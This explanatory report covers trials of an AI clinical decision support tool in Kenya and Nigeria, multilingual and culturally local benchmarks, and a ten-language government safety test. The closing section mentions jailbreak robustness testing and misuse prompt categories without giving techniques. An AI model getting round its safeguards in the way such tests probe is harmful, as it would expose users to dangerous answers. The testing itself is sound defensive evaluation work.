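Penda Health is a private social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic records. Pressing it sent the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, which returned advice on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

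Many of the researchers who ran the trial also reviewed how this version worked between July and September 2024. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors in Kenya read 1,469 records and compared what the clinician first wrote, the model's advice and what the clinician wrote afterwards.

The panel found that 99% of the advice agreed with local guidelines and that 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate information. Some mistakes came from misreading the local context. The model interpreted "FGC", the clinicians' shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although readings tend to be lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

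Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of visits, including 362 in which the panel thought the model had given helpful advice about a risk in the clinician's plan. In 118 visits, clinicians used the advice to reduce a risk in their own first notes. Agweyu and colleagues put this at 22% of the times it could have helped. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and some or all of it appeared in the final notes in 67 of those (58%). Potentially harmful advice was therefore less common than helpful advice but more likely to end up in the notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by it.

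The 58% and the 22% are not quite comparable. The team rechecked the 37 most serious cases of harmful advice and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, while helpful advice usually requires a change, so inertia may explain some of the gap. The review also had no comparison group, and clinicians chose when to press the button, so it cannot show whether care was better with AI Consult than without it.

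### Fewer errors in clinicians' notes

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The new version checks the notes each time a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red box signals a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda also added Kenyan guidelines and details of its own clinics to the model's instructions.

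In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this version across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given it to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. These clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Managers and colleagues then began coaching them and showed them how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers.

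| Type of error | Reduction with AI, first month | Reduction with AI, after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough that they could have been due to chance. By the end, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in about 20% of visits. The figure stayed near 40% for the other clinicians, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing alerts. Coaching probably helped, but Penda also made the tool faster during the first month, so the comparison over time doesn't show how much each contributed.

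These reductions are in errors that other doctors found by reading notes. OpenAI selected 108 physicians from several countries, including 29 from Kenya, to read a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the care from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For a quarter of the visits, two physicians scored each visit, and they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one.

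A more serious problem is that the tool changes the notes as well as the care. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who always explained a medicine's side effects, but began writing this down only after the software prompted them, would appear to have improved. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% when physicians graded the notes and 21.5% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because a language model was also checking the notes as the clinicians wrote them.

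The study also had limited independence. Most of its authors worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze and report the results.

The figures also imply that the physicians found an error in roughly 35% of diagnoses and 57% of treatment plans in the group without AI. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, few reported that they were not feeling better. About 60% didn't answer, but among those who did, the share was 4.3% in the group without AI and 3.8% in the AI group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the errors evidently didn't stop people from recovering within a week or so, so it was doubtful that reducing errors would measurably improve short-term health.

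### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

The Kenyan trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after that study ended, and used the same tool. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool with one patient could apply it to later patients treated without it.

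The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

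Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI advice (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%). Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. From the raw counts,

odds with AI = 102 / 4,591 = 0.0222

odds without AI = 94 / 4,560 = 0.0206

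odds ratio = 0.0222 / 0.0206 = 1.08.

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and here a ratio below 1 favours the AI. The odds of failure were 8% higher with AI in the raw data but 23% lower after adjustment. The adjusted interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so it includes no difference. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and added that it was not statistically significant. That is the adjusted figure, and the actual number of failures was slightly higher with AI.

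### Why the raw and adjusted results point opposite ways

The most likely explanation is that the clinics contributed very different shares of patients to the two groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI group, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group will have more failures overall even if the tool helps at every clinic.

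An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

Failures are less common with AI in each clinic but more common overall, because most of the AI patients went to clinic A. Adjusting for clinic in effect compares patients within the same clinic. The trial's model did this and also allowed for differences between clinicians, so that a few with unusually many failures would not dominate the result. Its estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, although the estimate for each clinic was very imprecise.

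The adjusted figure is better for judging the tool. But there were only 196 failures across 103 clinicians, an average of fewer than two each, which is little information for estimating how clinics and clinicians differ. The result is weak evidence of a benefit, since even its direction depends on the adjustment.

### Better notes and unheeded alerts

The trial's expert panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and the notes were clearly better with AI. The odds ratio for a higher rating was 1.74 for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness.

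An odds ratio is close to the ratio of two percentages only when the event is rare. Treatment failure was rare, but good notes may not have been, so these figures don't mean that good notes were 70% more common. If 60% of notes were good without AI, for example, the odds would be 60/40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 2.61, which corresponds to 72% good notes. The share of good notes would have risen by only a fifth, though that would still be a useful improvement. The software also let clinicians copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the higher ratings may have been for the model's text.

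Measures that depended less on a reader's opinion differed little with AI. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI and 79% without. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults with AI and 5.5% without, again a difference that chance could explain. Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI, more than the $0.04 per patient cost of running the model. However, the researchers added this cost comparison afterwards, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

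The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, including some in which they followed part of the advice. This figure covers only these serious alerts, not all visits, but the main problem with the alerts seems to have been how clinicians responded to the advice.

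### Notes and patients in Nigeria

Both Kenyan studies judged the quality of care largely from notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that tested whether doctors who read the notes agree with doctors who have examined the patient. The study took place at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

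The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them give better care. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out necessary medicines slightly less often but included more tests of little use.

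Academic doctors who read the notes rated the feedback much more favorably than the physicians who had seen the patients in person. The academic doctors reviewed 59 patients whose plans the physicians had rated as especially harmful or as having changed a lot, and judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. For the same patients, the physicians found a drop of 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

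Much of the disagreement seemed to come from patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected these patients to benefit more from the extra care the model recommended than the physicians on site did, and they may have been right. They had more training and may have given more weight to future risks. The physicians on site had met the patients, and may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to take the pills.

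Laboratory tests provided an objective check. The model's feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests. It also led them to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one of each was positive. The feedback did not significantly improve the match between treatments and patients' actual conditions. The study can't show whether the advice would have improved anyone's health, because the physicians treated every patient without it.

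### No benefit, a small one, or advice not followed

The Kenyan trial rules out a large reduction in treatment failure within two weeks. Its designers had planned for AI to halve failures from 2% to 1%, an odds ratio of about 0.5, and the lower end of the interval is 0.55.

A smaller benefit could easily have escaped it. The adjusted results correspond to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be worth having at four cents each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

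1.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 16,200

The 1.5 is the trial's own adjustment, made because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The total is about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as the trial enrolled. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, and Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients.

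The results are just as compatible with no benefit. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that much of primary care deals with common conditions, some of which clear up on their own. Better advice about a cold may make no difference to the patient. It could matter more for high blood pressure or diabetes, but a 14-day follow-up would miss most of that benefit. More diagnoses of high blood pressure might lead to a benefit later, but the trial found no increase in them.

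Perhaps the advice was good but clinicians did not use enough of it. The red-alert figures support this, as does the larger fall in errors after coaching began in the earlier study. In that study, an infant with low oxygen died after the software issued several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice because it was meant to reflect ordinary conditions. Some control clinicians may also have used AI Consult in the months before the trial and kept the habits they learned, which would make the groups more alike.

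The Nigerian results suggest that getting health workers to follow more of the advice might not solve the problem. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought the plan closer. Following every suggestion would have meant accepting much more of the unhelpful advice too. The Kenyan red alerts were better, at least in the opinion of doctors who read the notes, so stricter follow-up might make sense for serious alerts but not for every suggestion. A trial could test this by giving all clinicians the tool and randomly assigning some of them to receive coaching.

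On current evidence, a health ministry could reasonably expect AI Consult to produce more complete notes at a low running cost, but it could not count on the tool to improve patients' health. The trial found no safety problem linked to the tool, with 14 hospital admissions or deaths in the AI group and 17 in the other group, but it was too small to rule out a rare harm.

### Other clinics and newer models

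Penda's 16 clinics share an owner, a record system and a training programme, so they are not 16 independent settings. They are urban and private, with laboratories and pharmacies on site, although *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* notes that their patients include many people from informal settlements. Penda had also used similar software for years. Korom and colleagues report that an earlier system of fixed reminders, together with other quality work, had raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

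It is unclear whether the tool would do better or worse in a rural public clinic. The trial paper suggests that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement, so the same tool might help more elsewhere. The safety review, which shares several authors with the trial paper, stresses that Penda's clinicians could act on the tool's advice because they had the tests, drugs and internet connection it required. Both effects are plausible, and they work in opposite directions. For example, a clinic with many errors to correct but no laboratory might gain little from a recommendation to order a blood test.

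The choice of model is another limit. Penda picked GPT-4o partly for its speed, since advice that arrives after the patient has left is useless, and OpenAI's newer models are far more capable. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared somewhat newer models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, with Kenyan clinicians, but it used 507 written cases, so it adds evidence about the models' answers but not about patient outcomes. A better model might miss fewer problems and raise fewer pointless alerts, but it would still depend on what the clinician types. When Abaluck's team in Nigeria gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan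 away from the physician's.

Research in Rwanda has moved from written questions to real consultations. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash et al., 2025) describes a study in two more districts, Nyabihu and Musanze, that records community health workers talking with patients. A model uses the transcript to suggest a diagnosis, a treatment plan and whether to refer the patient, and an expert panel judges the result (PATH, *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*). The study will show how a model handles incomplete, untidy speech, which the first Rwandan test filtered out. Because the study is observational, it can't settle whether patients recover better.

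Deployment is moving faster than trials. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million investment in AI tools for primary care across 1,000 clinics, according to The Borgen Project. A programme of that size could include enough patients, which the Kenyan trial did not, provided the clinics adopt the tools at different times in a random order and record the same outcomes before and after adoption.

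## Testing what language models know across languages and countries

The Rwandan, Kenyan and Nigerian studies each tested language models in one country. Companies offer the same models almost everywhere, in dozens of languages, so evaluators also need tests that cover many countries. They can translate an English test, so that a model gets the same questions in every language, or they can ask people in each country to write questions, which are more likely to cover what people there need to know.

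### Translating an English exam

MMLU is a set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers have long used it to compare language models, often machine-translating it to test them in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) built a more careful version in 42 languages, including English, and examined the problems with using machine-translated versions.

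The team first translated every question with Google Translate rather than a language model, because models tend to favour text they produced themselves, which could have given some of the tested models an advantage. The amount of human checking then varied by language. Paid professionals corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions. Volunteers corrected some of the questions in another 11 languages, each of which needed at least 50 human-translated questions to qualify. For ten more, including Swahili and Yoruba, the team used professional translations that OpenAI had published. The other 16 languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Somali, have only machine translations.

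Professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language, and volunteers edited 362. Singh and colleagues warn that this difference probably reflects how much time each group had, so a low number of edits doesn't mean that the machine translation was good.

Machine translation can also make a model look better than it is. Although models generally scored higher on human translations than on machine translations in French, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored clearly higher on the machine translations in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues think this is because much of the Yoruba in the models' training data was itself machine-translated. If so, a machine-translated test overstates how well a model will understand Yoruba as people write it.

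### Questions that assume a country

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would keep its American content. To measure this, 200 annotators read 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. Each question went to at least three annotators, who judged whether it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them said it did, and as culturally agnostic otherwise.

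The annotators labelled 792 questions (28%) as sensitive. Of the ones tied to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and of those tied to a single region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. A Hindi translation of such a question mostly tests what a model knows about the United States.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language, on the whole sample and on each part. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions, by 3.7 places in total, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the sensitive questions.

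Cultural knowledge may explain only some of that difference. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. Humanities also supply 56% of the sensitive questions but only 10% of the agnostic ones, so a model that is better at history than at mathematics would rank higher on the sensitive set than on the agnostic one, even without more cultural knowledge. The mix of subjects probably also explains why the large open models scored higher on the sensitive questions (66.8%) than on the agnostic ones (61.6%). But in a smaller version of the test, with 200 questions of each kind per language, models did worse on the sensitive questions.

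Large open models kept fairly stable rankings, moving an average of 0.67 places on the sensitive questions, compared with 1.97 for mid-size models. The choice of questions therefore mattered most to someone choosing a mid-size model.

### A faithful translation with the wrong answer

Labels like these can miss questions whose answers depend on the country. An invented example is the exam question "A healthy baby is born in hospital to healthy parents. Should the baby routinely receive BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, soon after birth?" The answer is no in the United States, where tuberculosis is rare, and yes in Kenya, where it is common.

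A translator can put a question written for Americans into flawless Swahili and still leave the American answer in the key. Models are then scored as correct for giving American advice and incorrect for giving advice that is right for a Kenyan family. Adding "in the United States" to the question would make the key correct, but the question would then test, in Swahili, knowledge of American practice. Testing whether a model is useful in Kenya requires someone who knows Kenyan practice to change the key.

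Annotators could easily overlook a medical question whose answer varies by country if it doesn't name a country or mention a custom. In *Global MMLU*, they labelled only 19 of 350 medical questions as culturally sensitive, and none of the 50 on clinical knowledge. Many of those questions probably have the same answer everywhere, especially in subjects such as anatomy, but nobody asked doctors in other countries whether they would choose a different option.

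*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why medical knowledge from one place might not fully apply in another. The best age for a vaccination can depend on when health workers can reach a community. A rash looks different on dark skin. Cancer patients in many African communities first see a doctor much later than patients in Western countries, which changes what the doctor should do at that visit. The right treatment also depends on which drugs and equipment are available.

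### Medical questions written in Africa

Olatunji and colleagues collected 15,275 English questions and answers from 621 contributors in 16 countries. They paid contributors, told them to use only African sources, and limited each to 300 questions. Clinicians checked the questions and answers against medical reference works and admitted only contributors whose work had at least 80% positive ratings.

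The set includes 3,910 multiple-choice exam questions from experts, including medical school professors, and another 10,000 questions that patients might ask. For the patient questions, contributors read a short scenario, such as one about a roommate with stomach pain who is about to see a doctor, and wrote what they would want to know.

On the experts' exam questions, the 30 models scored between 17% and 79%, with GPT-4o the highest. GPT-4o scored 8.9 percentage points lower than on questions from the US medical licensing exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 5.6 points lower and the very small Gemma-2B 15.5 points lower. Both sets are in English, so a change of language can't explain the gap. (The set therefore can't show how models serve patients who speak no English, which Rutunda and colleagues could partly test with their Kinyarwanda questions.)

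It is less clear how much of the gap comes from African medicine. Different people wrote the two exams, and one may simply be harder. Models did better on questions that named an African place than on the others. Olatunji and colleagues found this counter-intuitive and noted that trainees had written most of the questions with place names. The writers' seniority may have affected difficulty more than the African content did. Giving both exams to the same doctors would help settle this.

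### Everyday questions in more than 100 languages

*Global PIQA* (2025) covers far more languages, with questions about everyday life. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked questions in languages they speak. Each locally written question describes a situation and offers two solutions. An average native speaker should know which is right. One group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends, and another read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted everything by hand.

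The organisers selected 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties. They prioritised questions about local foods, customs and similar matters, which make up 60% of the final set. Native speakers checked nearly every question more than once, and the last round still led to changes in 7.3% of them.

The project also has a translated half, with 103 questions in 131 language varieties. Two English speakers wrote the questions on topics such as how objects behave, and avoided local references so that the questions would be easy to translate. Gemini translated them and native speakers corrected the translations. Some questions still did not translate well. At least 25 varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve", which made a question about sugar ambiguous. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east and west, so the organisers dropped two questions from that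 version.

The project has since tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some averaged over 90% on both halves. Gemma 4 31B, the best model with public weights, averaged 88.1% for European languages on the translated half but only 60.5% for sub-Saharan African ones. In a few languages, even the best model of any kind did badly.

The raw scores on the two halves are not comparable, because the translated questions have four options and the local ones two. Blind guessing would score 25% on the first and 50% on the second. If we assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is

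(score − chance) / (100% − chance).

The table applies this to the best score in six languages.

| Language | Translated: score | Translated: corrected | Local: score | Local: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 55% | 89% | 78% |
| Lingala | 92% | 89% | 72% | 44% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 93% | 76% | 52% |

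The correction can reverse a conclusion. Across all languages, Gemma 4 scored 82.4% on the translated half and 84.9% on the local half, which suggests that the local questions were slightly easier for it. After correction, it scored 77% on the translated half and 70% on the local half, which suggests that the local questions were harder.

In Lingala and Malagasy, the best models understood the language well enough to answer the translated questions but did much worse on the local ones. *Global PIQA* attributes this to weaker cultural knowledge. In Isoko, the models did better on the local questions, perhaps because the local authors wrote easier ones or because the translations read unnaturally. Each group of authors set its own level of difficulty, so a low local score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. With only 100 questions, a score of 72% also has a margin of error of about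 plus or minus nine points.

### Separating the language from the country

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI, cites two older studies on uneven performance. *MEGAVERSE*, first released in 2023, evaluated models in 83 languages. In *BLEnD* (2024), Myung, Lee and colleagues found that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

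Myung and colleagues wrote 500 question templates, such as one about common snacks for preschool children, and used them for 16 countries and regions. Five local people usually answered each question, and a model's short answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. The 79% and 12% are averages over 16 models available by mid-2024, some much weaker than others.

Those models answered questions about the United States in English and questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, so the language and the country changed together. When the local language was low-resource, models did better on the same questions in English. Some of the gap is therefore due to the models' weaker Amharic rather than ignorance of Ethiopia. The country also matters, since GPT-4 scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea with both sets of questions in Korean, although the team had trouble finding enough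 North Koreans to supply the answers.

A follow-up, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), makes it easier to separate the two. It collected answers for 17 more pairs of language and country and ran a contest in which 62 teams submitted systems. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model used as a baseline, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions, as did the top-ranked entry, which gave GPT-5.2 relevant passages about each region.

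| GPT-4.1's score on questions about | In a local language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| France | 78.6% (French) | 67.4% |
| Japan | 66.4% (Japanese) | 54.0% |
| Ireland | 41.0% (Irish) | 60.0% |
| Morocco | 31.2% (Arabic) | 43.4% |
| Sri Lanka | 38.6% (Tamil) | 47.4% |
| Singapore | 65.2% (Tamil) | 85.2% |

The difference between France in French and Ireland in Irish is 37.6 points. It has three parts:

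(78.6 − 67.4) + (67.4 − 60.0) + (60.0 − 41.0) = 11.2 + 7.4 + 19.0 = 37.6.

The model scored 11.2 points higher when answering in French instead of English, and 19.0 points lower when answering in Irish instead of English. When both countries' questions were in English, the gap was 7.4 points, so most of the difference came from the languages. The country mattered more between Singapore and Sri Lanka, with Singapore 37.8 points ahead in English and 26.6 points ahead in Tamil.

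### Leaked questions and strict marking

The 12% figure for Ethiopia is out of date, but researchers can't update it simply by giving the old questions to new models. Some contest entries got near-perfect scores on the original Ethiopian questions and perfect scores on the Chinese ones. These scores don't show that newer models know much more about Ethiopian life, because the questions and answers had been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think Gemini and GPT-5 may have been trained on them. They therefore used the newly collected answers for their main results, but these don't cover Ethiopia.

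The same problem could affect AfriMed-QA. Its questions were new when Olatunji and colleagues ran their tests, but according to Georgia Tech, Google's medical model MedGemma now uses the set. If Google trained MedGemma on the questions, its score would be weak evidence of how well it answers new ones.

Marking can also create a gap between languages. The contest's software compared a model's words with the list of local answers after removing differences such as grammatical endings. It didn't accept answers that were only close in meaning, because "bread" can be wrong where people eat croissants. This matching works poorly for languages whose words change form a lot. When one team had people mark its Farsi answers, the score rose by 18 points. A language model used to grade the answers could recognise more wordings but may be unreliable in some languages.

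Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, but they are much easier. GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on those in the contest. The wrong options were answers from other countries, so the model only had to pick the one that fitted. People don't normally give a chatbot four possible answers, so the short-answer scores are closer to ordinary use.

Scores on these tests don't directly measure how much a model knows. In the original *BLEnD* data, the most common answer averaged only 3.2 votes out of 5, so another local person would sometimes disagree with all five. It helps to compare a model's score with a human one. In *CulturalBench* (2024), a set of 1,696 questions about 45 regions, people scored 92.4%, while leading models of the time scored between 28.7% and 61.5% on the hard version. The models often failed when a question had several right answers, such as one about which utensils Chinese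 people usually use.

Web search doesn't easily fill these gaps. *MSQA* (2026), another test with questions written in the original languages, found that searching the web gave models only limited and uneven gains. The models had misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol in 47.3% of their wrong answers. In the contest, one team found that giving a model documents to consult improved its answers about Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes worsened those about the United States and Britain.

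### Scripts and tokens

Writing systems can affect scores even when the questions and marking are fair. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers choose the fragments by counting which are common in a large collection of text that usually includes a lot of English. A common English word is often a single token, while an Amharic word may be split into many.

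A token limit then leaves less room for text in Amharic than in English. *Global PIQA*, for example, allowed Gemini and Claude 1,024 tokens of reasoning before each answer. Such a limit could put some languages at a disadvantage if the model reasons in the language of the question, but not if it reasons in English. None of the comparisons above isolates this effect. Evaluators could look for it by raising the limit and checking whether scores rise more in some languages than in others.

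### Voice agents

People who phone a company's automated service also depend on its speech recognition. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents by having another program play the customer in a spoken conversation. It scores how accurately the agent carried out the task and how good the conversation was. An agent that follows the right procedure can still fail if it mishears a confirmation code or responds so slowly that the caller hangs up.

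None of the 12 systems tested scored above 0.5 out of 1 on both measures. Accents and background noise lowered average scores by up to 0.31, depending on the system and the measure. The first scenarios were in English. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* has 213 scenarios in three areas of business and previews a multilingual extension. Translating the scenarios won't be enough for a realistic test, because callers in another country also have different names, addresses and ways of reading out numbers.

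### Choosing between translated and local tests

To find out whether a model performs worse in Swahili than in English, a developer needs the same questions in both languages. A translated test works if native speakers have corrected it and the answers don't depend on the country, as in physics and arithmetic. A high score in Swahili would show that the model can apply its knowledge in that language, but not that it has the knowledge Kenyans need.

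A Kenyan health ministry choosing between two models should test them on questions that Kenyan clinicians have written. It doesn't matter if those questions are harder than Ghanaian clinicians' questions, since both models answer the same Kenyan set. The difference in difficulty matters only if someone uses the two sets to claim that a model works better in Ghana than in Kenya. Some general evidence also supports local tests. *Global PIQA* cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who found that scores on localised tests agreed better with people's judgements of model quality than scores on translated tests did.

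The *Global PIQA* questions reflect the lives of the local researchers who wrote them, and these researchers may know little about how farmers or older people in their country live. Writing and checking new questions for every country is also expensive, and once they are published, developers can train models on them.

*BLEnD* combines the two approaches by using the same questions everywhere and having local people answer them. Evaluators could do the same with the tuberculosis vaccine question by translating it word for word and having American and Kenyan doctors write separate answer keys.

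## A ten-language safety test run by government institutes

Knowledge tests in many languages don't measure whether a model will decline a harmful request in each of them. Developers train models to decline such requests, but this training can work less well outside English, particularly in low-resource languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testing for this requires people who can recognise a dangerous answer in languages such as Telugu or Farsi, and few organisations have them for ten languages. Several governments have therefore tested models together.

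The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a network of public bodies that evaluate AI, began in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that in December 2025 the members confirmed a new focus on the science of measurement and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's joint tests are a form of distributed evaluation.

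### Matching methods in the 2024 pilot

For the first exercise, the US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 5 percentage points between institutes, even though all three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

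The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the 94.8% in the UK and 96.4% in the US. That increase is about as large as the median loss of accuracy that the review of fetal ultrasound systems found in external validation, so evaluators could easily mistake a software mismatch for a transfer gap.

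In a reading test, the institutes deliberately varied their instructions. The model scored 73.3% with the UK's basic instructions and 82.7% with more detailed ones that the US team had spent time refining. The US institute also ran a translated knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were always in English. Members who discussed the results thought native speakers could help make such comparisons fairer.

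### Dividing the work by language

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the models for all ten languages on its open-source software, Moonshot, while native speakers in several countries translated the prompts and graded the answers. A gap between the Korean and French results, for example, could therefore come from differences between the graders but not from differences in software. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems as a check.

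A first summary of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), names the models as Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), calls them Model A and Model B without revealing which is which. One officially supports languages including French, Mandarin, Japanese and Korean, while the other officially supports only English.

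The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, which the organisers took from three existing collections:

| Category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

A model resists misuse if it keeps to its rules when a user tries to get around them. The institutes call this robustness to jailbreaking. The set also included some harmless prompts.

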